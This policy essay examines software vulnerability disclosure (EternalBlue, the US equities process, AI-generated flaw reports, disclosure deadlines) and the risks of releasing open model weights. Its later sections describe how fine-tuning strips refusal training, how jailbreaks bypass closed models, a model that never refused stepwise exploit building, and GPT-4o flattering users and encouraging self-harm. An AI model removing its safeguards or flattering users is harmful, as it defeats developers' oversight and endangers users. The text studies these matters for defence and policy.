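| Flaws | About 200 zero-days with exploits from one private group | More than 4,300 from public records, including those of Chrome, Firefox and Android |
| What counts as rediscovery | The flaw becomes public after the group has found it | Two parties report the same flaw |
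| Rate | About 5.7% a year | 15% to 20% a year |

A government holding 100 flaws would expect outsiders to find about 6 of them within a year by the first estimate, or 15 to 20 by the second. For Android alone, Herr and his co-authors estimate that about 20% of flaws are rediscovered within 90 days, the length of Project Zero's deadline.

The RAND and Harvard figures differ partly because the studies looked at different flaws. The private group chose flaws that it could exploit and expected to last, while the public records include many that were easier to find. Browsers and phones also attract many researchers who compete for rewards and often run similar tools on the same new code, so they find the same flaws. The RAND figure is probably the better guide for a spy agency's most carefully chosen flaws, and the Harvard figure for an ordinary report to a browser maker.

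Both studies miss anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet, including criminals and other governments, whose discoveries matter most. So both rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The agency's exploit for the flaw, called EternalBlue, was later stolen. According to *The Washington Post* in May 2017, the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft.

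Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May attackers, whom the US and British governments later identified as North Korean, used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files to extort payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of NHS trusts in England. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread the same day by triggering a shut-off mechanism in the code. In June the makers of another destructive program, NotPetya, used the same exploit.

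WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, so its victims could in principle have protected themselves, although Microsoft had not offered a free patch for some older versions of Windows until the attack. Critics of the NSA can answer that if the agency had reported the flaw in 2012, everyone would have had five years to install a patch. The agency's defenders can point to the intelligence it gathered in those years, though nobody outside the government can check its value.

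Rediscovery rates would have been a poor guide to this decision. By RAND's estimate, there was about a 75% chance that nobody else would publish the flaw within five years, which makes keeping it secret look fairly safe. But a theft ended the secrecy, and the thieves got a finished weapon as well as knowledge of the flaw. The agency should have included the security of its own computers in its estimate of T.

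### The US equities process

The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep software flaws secret. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The process dates from about 2010, and the White House published its charter in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack.

An agency that learns of a software flaw unknown to the maker submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies have five business days to object. If they disagree, they discuss the case and take it to a review board. The board includes the departments of Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, as well as the intelligence agencies and the military. It votes if it can't reach consensus. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much intelligence the flaw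 yields, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if the secret came out. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. Otherwise, the board reviews the flaw each year.

This gives defensive agencies a vote they would not have if the NSA decided alone, although the NSA also runs the process's secretariat. In 2015 the NSA announced that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure does not measure how dangerous the rest were, or how long the NSA used flaws before disclosing them, so EternalBlue would count as disclosed even though the agency used it first.

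The charter also exempts some flaws that come with confidentiality agreements. When the FBI paid a contractor to open a dead attacker's iPhone in 2016, it said publicly that it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review. A government can avoid the review by buying access to a tool without buying the details of the flaw it exploits.

### Too many reports

All of these rules date from when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person and a lot of time. The number of new vulnerabilities in 2026 had reached 100,000 by November, more than double the 2025 total, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

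Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software. The totals for 2 November 2026 show where the backlog is.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

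Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. Human review limits how many candidates move to the next stage. To avoid this limit, Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for all of them. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. Some of the rest had been reported only recently, and patches take time.

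VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much less favourable. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 1,654 marked as duplicates. It also found that attackers had used just two of the 442 flaws with public identifiers that it could attribute to Anthropic. That so few were used is some comfort, but it doesn't show that the others were harmless, because attackers are less likely to use a flaw that defenders find first and patch.

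Daniel Stenberg is the lead maintainer of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that the first wave of AI-written reports described functions and crashes that did not exist. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports. The reports then improved, which made the problem worse in one respect, because a maintainer can't dismiss a plausible report at a glance. Assessing each one takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

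In October curl received about ten reports a day for several days, and Stenberg spent most of a week sorting them. On 5 November a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg notes that the project had asked for the scan, that the scanner rated 44 of them as low severity, and that somebody else with a capable model would probably have reported them anyway. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were confirmed as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

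The tools have also made curl safer. A Japanese account of Stenberg's experience, @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), reports that AI analysis led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year. Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek* reports that one curl release in June 2026 fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, most of them found with AI. The previous record was 11, in 2016. One of the 18 had been in the code for more than 25 years. This evidence supports both sides of Rescorla's question, because researchers are removing old flaws faster than ever, but one of the world's most closely inspected programs still had many left.

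### Rediscovery and patches in the age of AI

If many people run similar models on the same code, they will find many of the same flaws. Google's reward programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online store in April 2026 and learned that ten people had reported it before him within six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes this case and a more serious one. Another researcher had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so they could prepare patches, but outsiders who had found the same type of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor was ready.

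Google's count of duplicates would rise with the number of reports even if the chance of rediscovery stayed the same. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more rediscovery as models improve, and the 2017 rates from RAND and Harvard probably no longer hold. None of this evidence gives a new yearly rate to replace them.

The time between a patch and an attack has shrunk as well. Anand used a language model to turn a published fix for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced specialists days. In the shop example, an attacker can therefore do almost as much with the patch on day 50 as with the full details on day 80, so the 30 days of silence mainly keep the details from defenders. Project Zero's old argument that its reports leave attackers with a lot of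 work is also weaker now, because a model can do some of that work.

### Shorter deadlines

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) that it would drop the extra 30 days and publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. The limit is 90 days at first, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 50, publication would come 40 days after the patch under the first limit, 10 days after it under the second, and 20 days before it under the third.

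| Rule | Details become public | Time for users to install the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Day 80 | 30 days |
| Full 90 (from November 2026) | Day 90 | 40 days |
| Full 60 (from February 2027) | Day 60 | 10 days |
| Full 30 (from January 2028) | Day 30 | None: the details are public 20 days before the patch |

Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports it makes in January 2027. But it disagrees with Project Zero about patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait between a patch and the release of full technical details, and allows a 14-day extension for makers who are close to a fix. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead left timelines open-ended by default because bugs found by AI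 might be complex and take longer to fix.

Vendors that Project Zero consulted feared that an abrupt change would expose users while companies were still learning to fix flaws faster. They also thought that companies might fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a more serious one that didn't, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Silvanovich therefore phased in the change. Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

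In the example above, a 30-day deadline did more harm than good because meeting it was too expensive. If AI halved the cost of producing a patch, the maker would meet the deadline, and the total would fall to about $64,000, less than in any row of the earlier table. A large company whose AI models write and test fixes may soon be in that position. Stenberg is not, because he spends most of his time deciding whether reports are correct, and he can't hire more staff when a deadline approaches.

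When Project Zero defended publishing unpatched flaws, it also assumed that there would be few of them. It had published 95 out of 2,131 when it argued that a small number makes no real difference to attackers. If many makers miss the 30-day deadline and reports keep arriving at several a week, the number will no longer be small. Anthropic has already found its 90-day deadline hard to enforce. In November it had still not published serious flaws that were past the deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

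Stenberg's project chose a different way to save time. Since 26 October it has handled every flaw of low or medium severity in public from the start and kept only the serious ones private, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, explains. This is full disclosure for flaws where an attack would do limited harm. It spares the maintainers the work of keeping secrets, and people who find the same flaw later can see that somebody has already reported it. But a "medium" flaw can be serious for some users, and they may have no patch for days while the flaw is public.

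Faster publication helps least with systems that nobody can update quickly, such as industrial equipment. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for these. Silvanovich urges makers to plan other protections, such as temporarily switching off the part of a program that contains the flaw. Defenders also gain time if they can use a powerful bug-finding model before the public can, as happened with GLM-5.3.

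## What is given away when model weights are released

A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people install the patch, but downloaded model weights keep working as long as somebody has a copy. The model can also help with many subjects, including software flaws and viruses.

### Information and capability

If the cook from the earlier example follows a complete recipe for puff pastry and fails, a second recipe won't help much, because she doesn't know which step went wrong. But she can describe the result to a language model, which might suggest that the butter was too warm. If the next batch fails in a different way, she can ask again. The model can also adapt the recipe to her oven and flour. If it has access to other software, it can do some of the work itself, such as ordering the ingredients.

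A paper gives its reader information, but what he can do with it depends on his own skill. A model can also supply some of the skill. This matters in biology, where beginners have been kept from causing harm more by lack of skill than by lack of published facts. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can operate other software, on specialised biology programs. The agents managed the first steps, which could reduce the expertise needed to use such programs. The study recommends testing whether agents can also produce useful designs with them.

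A model can't do the physical work of an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, describes getting information from a model as one small step towards a biological attack, because the attacker would still need materials, a working agent and a way to release it. A cyberattack has fewer physical steps, so a model can do a larger share of it.

Weights are also harder to inspect than a paper. The virologist can read her manuscript and mark the dangerous paragraph, but a developer can't read billions of numbers that way. It has to test the model with questions and tasks, and the tests may miss something. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also raises the possibility that a model could piece together harmful knowledge from harmless documents. In the formula, b and r each describe a single finding, but releasing a model changes both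 for many subjects at once, including some that the developer never tested.

Closed models also supply skill, so supplying skill is not by itself an argument against open weights. Open and closed models differ in what the developer can do after release.

| | Published paper | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers follow-up questions | No | Yes, unless a safeguard blocks them | Yes |
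| Carries out tasks on a computer | No | Yes, within the developer's limits | Yes |
| Who can monitor its use | Nobody | The developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can cut off a user | Nobody | The developer | Nobody, if the user runs the copy |
| What happens after a mistake | The journal prints a correction, but old copies remain | The developer changes the model for everyone | The developer releases a new version, but old copies remain |

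Downloaded weights are as useful as a closed model and as hard to take back as a paper.

### What the developer gives up

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Because CAISI did not use Z.AI's service, Z.AI could not have noticed any misuse or stopped it by closing an account.

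Z.AI's model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. A developer that keeps its weights private could respond to such a gap by adding a filter for all its users at once. Z.AI can add a filter to its own service and improve the next model, but it can't change the copies people already have. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter off.

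The developer can forbid certain uses in the model's licence, but this helps only if the developer can find and stop people who break the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems*. Even if OpenAI had stopped offering the file, it couldn't have deleted the copies people already had.

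A closed developer can shorten T in the formula by withdrawing a model as soon as it discovers a problem. With open weights, T lasts until someone else releases a model that is at least as capable, so it may be short when several companies are close behind.

Some control remains after a model's weights are released. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent, and many users reach open models through a hosting company. A host can monitor requests and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. But a user with something to hide can choose a host that doesn't do this, or buy the hardware.

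Released weights retain a model's refusal training, but RAND researchers tested several capable open models in 2026 and found the models' safeguards easy and cheap to remove.

### Safeguards that resist tampering

Since 2023, researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive later modification. They usually measure success by how many fine-tuning steps it takes to restore the dangerous ability. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

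Existing methods of protecting released models against tampering have a poor record. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers had consistently undone them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. O'Brien's team also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. It worked well against hostile prompts but quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology.

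The usual explanation is that training at the end of a model's development hides knowledge without erasing it. The model learned biology from an enormous amount of text, and the safeguard changes it only slightly. Further training disrupts that change and makes the knowledge accessible again.

A safeguard that takes many steps to undo still makes misuse harder. *Open Technical Problems* accepts that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and sets the more modest goal of making this burdensome. Two things weaken even that protection. First, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as AI agents get better at engineering, a person who lacks the expertise to modify a model can have an agent do it. Second, only one person has to remove the safeguard, because he can then share the altered copy with everyone else. *Open Technical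 Problems* reports that people have already made thousands of open text models with disabled safeguards. Metasploit similarly let many people use exploits that a few had written.

Guerra doubts that safeguards will ever be fully tamper-resistant. A cautious developer should therefore test what the model can do without safeguards, on the assumption that users will remove them. Few developers seem to do this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed practices for testing open models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the proposed standard, and most met no part of it.

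### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

If knowledge hidden in a model is easy to recover, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). They trained some models on all the text and others after removing documents related to biological threats.

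The filter had two stages. The first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, and passed the rest, which were more than 90% of the total. The second used a small language model to check whether the flagged documents were about the hazardous subject. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Running both stages used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

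The team measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but is not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46%, when random guessing would give 25%. So the team removed questions that models could answer without reading them, and added a harder test in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

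The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This is a large improvement, but the test was small by the standards of a well-funded attacker. It used text equal to about 0.06% of the original training data and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

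A more basic weakness of filtering is that someone can supply the missing information later. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the summaries with fine-tuning defeated every defence the team tried.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it without help, so the model would add little. That is true when one passage answers the question. It is less convincing for a beginner who has found twenty technical papers and understands none of them, because explaining and combining sources is one of the main things people use models for. Filtering removes the facts a model has memorised, but leaves much of its ability to explain a text and apply it to the user's problem.

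Filtering also works better for some hazards than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as producing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems* adds that filtering was ineffective in one attempt, for gpt-oss, and that nobody knows whether it can work for subjects like computer security, where attackers and defenders need almost the same knowledge. Removing every document about software flaws would also leave a model unable to help fix them.

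The 6.9-billion-parameter models were also much weaker than the leading open models. A stronger model might infer more from what remains, or need fewer examples to learn what the developer left out.

### Biological models without viral data

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. Evo 2, an open-weight model, learned to predict DNA much as a language model predicts words. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria, which preserved much of the model's value for research.

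This omission is easier to define than a filter for dangerous text, because databases label sequences by organism. It may also be easier to reverse, because viral genomes are in public databases and someone who wants to restore the missing subject doesn't have to write or collect the material.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested the omission by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the kind of viral sequences that its developers had excluded. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well it modelled viral sequences, predicted the effects of mutations, and predicted how harmful a virus is. They also examined the model's internal activity, which might contain useful information that its ordinary output did not reveal.

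Other groups are asking the same question. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) mentions work on whether data exclusion survives hostile fine-tuning, and separate work on prompting DNA models towards sequences related to pathogens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares filtered protein models, as they are trained on viral data, with unfiltered models of the same size. This comparison is useful because it can measure durability by the computing power a filtered model needs to catch up. Leaving out the viral data is a serious obstacle if catching up takes half as much computing power as training a new model, but a minor one if it takes a thousandth.

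So far, safeguards seem less durable when only a narrow topic is left out of a model's training data. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that removing a whole scientific or engineering field can build lasting safeguards into a model, but removing a niche scientific topic does not. One plausible reason is that a model that has learned how genes work in general has already learned most of what it needs to understand viruses.

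### Knowledge in a removable module

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who should have it, such as a vaccine maker who downloads the model for help with virology. The developer could train one model with virology data and another without it, but training a large model twice is very expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to produce versions of a model with and without sensitive knowledge from a single training run. The work comes from AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic. For each sensitive subject, their method adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions, but training mostly or only updates the module, so virology knowledge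 collects there. Developers can then delete the module to remove most of that knowledge, or leave the module in place for trusted users.

With four modules that can each be present or absent, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Training them separately would take 16 runs.

The team tried the method first on children's stories and then on an 800-million-parameter model trained on web pages, code and scientific papers. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and held up about as well when the team fine-tuned the model on the deleted material. When the team instead used a method that tries to remove knowledge after training, the same fine-tuning restored almost all of it.

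Tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters gave one encouraging result. The larger the model, the more removing a module reduced its ability in the removed subject, compared with a complete model of the same size. But the larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones. Absolute ability matters more for deciding whether to release weights, because an attacker cares about what the model can do, not how much better it might have been.

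A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text and then adds each sensitive subject as a separate attachment, did about as well as the modular method in the main tests. The modular method did better when several subjects were active together, and when half of the training text had no subject label. Missing labels are normal in real training data, so the second advantage could be important.

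A developer could use either method to publish weights without the sensitive parts and offer the full model only to vetted users. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open models safer, but it is still far from ready. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that no Claude model uses it and that the tests measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. Users could still supply the missing papers themselves, as they could with the filtered models, because the deleted part contains only what the model learned about a subject.

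### Closed models leak and change

Weights are a file, so they can be stolen even if the developer keeps them private, as the NSA's EternalBlue exploit was. A rival can also reproduce some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. Amodei says that large distillation operations can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and that many of the companies involved then release open weights.

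People also get past closed models' safeguards with carefully written prompts, or "jailbreaks". Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that jailbreaking is now common and relatively easy. *Open Technical Problems* notes that researchers have also weakened closed models' safeguards through the fine-tuning that some developers offer customers.

These leaks make closed models less safe than the table suggests, but the two kinds of release still differ. A developer that discovers a jailbreak in a closed model can block it for everyone and close the accounts that used it. Mindgard told Moonshot that it had jailbroken Moonshot's open-weight model, Kimi 2.6, but a fix would have protected only people who used Moonshot's service or installed a new version. Theft is more serious because, like release, it can't be undone. But a thief may keep the weights private, so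 that one capable group has them rather than everyone. By Lewis and colleagues' reasoning, that difference matters most when the likely attackers are unskilled, since they could not have stolen the weights themselves.

The developer's control also causes problems for honest users. A company can build a product on a closed model, only for an update to change how the model behaves or for the model to become unavailable. A scientist can't repeat an experiment on a version that the developer has withdrawn. CAISI had its own copy of GLM-5.2, so it knew exactly which version it was testing, and it warned that tests through a company's service might give different results. Open weights have also let independent researchers study how near-frontier models such as DeepSeek R1 work internally, which they can't do through a website.

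A closed developer could reduce some of these disadvantages by promising to keep old versions available and by giving researchers deeper access. Users would then have to rely on the developer to keep its promise, which they wouldn't need to do if they had a downloaded copy.

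## How much open models add to what attackers can do

Someone planning a crime can already use search engines, textbooks, criminal forums and closed AI models. If an open model provides only information they could have found elsewhere, releasing it changes little, even if its answers look alarming. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond the risk from what attackers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it.

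### The marginal-risk framework

The framework adapts a method that computer security specialists use to analyse threats. A regulator could use it to assess whether an open language model would increase email fraud against hospitals.

1. **Identify the threat.** The regulator specifies who would misuse the model and how, for example a small gang that sends fake invoices. A state would have different methods and more money.
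2. **Describe the existing risk.** The gang can already write such emails or copy old ones.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Spam filters stop many fraudulent emails, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The regulator asks whether the model would bring the gang more victims, or the same number for less work.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Hospitals might buy better filters, perhaps built on the same model.
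6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** These include how fast models will improve and how cheap they will become.

The fourth step depends on what the gang would use instead of an open model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it defrauds 100 hospitals a year without AI, 150 with a closed model that it has tricked into helping, and 160 with an open model. The open model adds 60 victims a year compared with no AI, but only 10 compared with the closed model. Kapoor and colleagues allow both comparisons, and warn against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work.

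They tried the framework on two kinds of misuse and reached opposite verdicts.

| | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Websites that remove known images |
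| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Several incidents with clear harm, because fine-tuned models let beginners target a specific person |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the models too | Hard, since the models run on a laptop or phone |
| Verdict in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still be right, but none of them could show by itself that open models had increased the risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

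### Each release changes the baseline

The conclusion about software flaws rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 could do part of the work of building exploits for the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. A developer that revises its risk estimate after such a finding can't recall the weights it has already released. Özcan and colleagues similarly urge developers and governments to keep safer choices available for a time when models may be more capable and harder to govern.

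An open model gets better at hacking after its release only if someone fine-tunes it or connects it to better software. People do both, so a test at release can underestimate what the model will eventually be able to do. But this is probably a smaller problem than the arrival of new models, each of which needs its own assessment.

A more serious difficulty is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten open models are released one after another, and each makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than it was before. A regulator who blocks only releases that add 20% or more would allow all ten, and attackers would then be 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start.

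The regulator could instead compare every model with what was available before the first release, which Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows because it permits hypothetical baselines. This comparison would show the total increase, but the tenth developer could truthfully say that withholding its model would prevent only the last 10%. A regulator using the framework can therefore estimate the effect of each release correctly and still allow, one release at a time, a total increase that nobody would have approved in advance.

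Closed models also add to what attackers can already do. If a company sells access to a model whose safeguards are easy to bypass, an equally capable open model adds less than it would have before. A developer of open models can therefore reasonably ask critics to compare its model with the closed models attackers can use, including any weaknesses in their safeguards.

### Early tests of biological risk

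In 2023 Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to play attackers trying to obtain the 1918 flu virus, and gave them a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safeguards. Some of the volunteers got much of the information they sought. But the study had no control group using only the internet, so nobody could tell how much the volunteers would have found without the model. Kapoor and colleagues criticised the study for not assessing the risk that already existed without the model, and noted that accurate information about pandemic pathogens was already online.

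In RAND's 2024 study, teams of three spent up to 80 hours planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. The control group had only the internet, while the other teams also had one of two language models. Expert judges scored how feasible each plan was. Kapoor and colleagues report that access to a model made no significant difference.

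That result answered the main criticism of the Llama test, but each team of three produced only one plan, so the study had few results to compare and could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only written plans, so it can't show whether models help beginners with laboratory skill, which the earlier discussion of tacit knowledge suggests is their main obstacle.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that tacit knowledge is much of an obstacle. They argue that the skill can be divided into smaller abilities, many of which a model could explain in words. On this view, a novice doesn't need an expert's feel for the work if a model can explain what to look for at each step. Testing this requires having novices try the work in a laboratory.

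### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

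The participants received a goal for each task but no instruction in how to achieve it. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off, so the trial resembled the use of an open model by someone who has removed its safeguards.

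The models made no detectable difference to how many people completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

But the trial had so few successes that it could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models preventing about three-quarters of successes or making success more than two and a half times as likely. If models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

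Other measures gave some signs of help:

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the second row narrowly missed statistical significance, while the one in the third row reached it. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out people who gave up, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people. The group with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

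Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the results. The results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, and almost certainly did not make most of them competent virologists.

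The participants' records suggest why. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials for another task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models grew more confident that a model would have helped.

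The trial supports part of Brent and McKelvey's argument, because people with models got further through the steps. But most still failed to finish, so the models of 2025 could not fully supply the missing skill. Five people succeeded with only the internet, which shows that a few determined beginners can learn this kind of work in eight weeks without AI, and that tacit knowledge was never a complete barrier.

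A real attacker could spend longer than the study's eight weeks or recruit somebody with experience. But he would have to obtain the equipment and materials that Hong and colleagues provided, and work in secret with something dangerous.

### Much larger effects on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested similar models on novices who worked only at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered difficult biology questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming skills usually did one long virology or coding task each, either with models or without.

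Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four sets of questions, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had much more time on some tasks.

The 4.16 figure may exaggerate the difference in plain scores. Zhang and colleagues report a largest improvement of about fourfold on any single set of questions, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The overall figure is therefore probably an odds ratio or another result from a statistical model. If it is an odds ratio, a novice who got 20% of answers right without an AI model would get about 51% right with one, which is still a large improvement, at about two and a half times as many correct answers.

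The four studies differ more in what they measured than in how good the models were.

| Study | Control group | What participants did | Effect of model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues (2023) | None | Looked for information about obtaining a virus | Unknown |
| RAND (2024) | Internet only | Planned an attack | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet only | Answered questions and did tasks on a computer | About four times as accurate |
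| Hong and colleagues | Internet only | Did laboratory work | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

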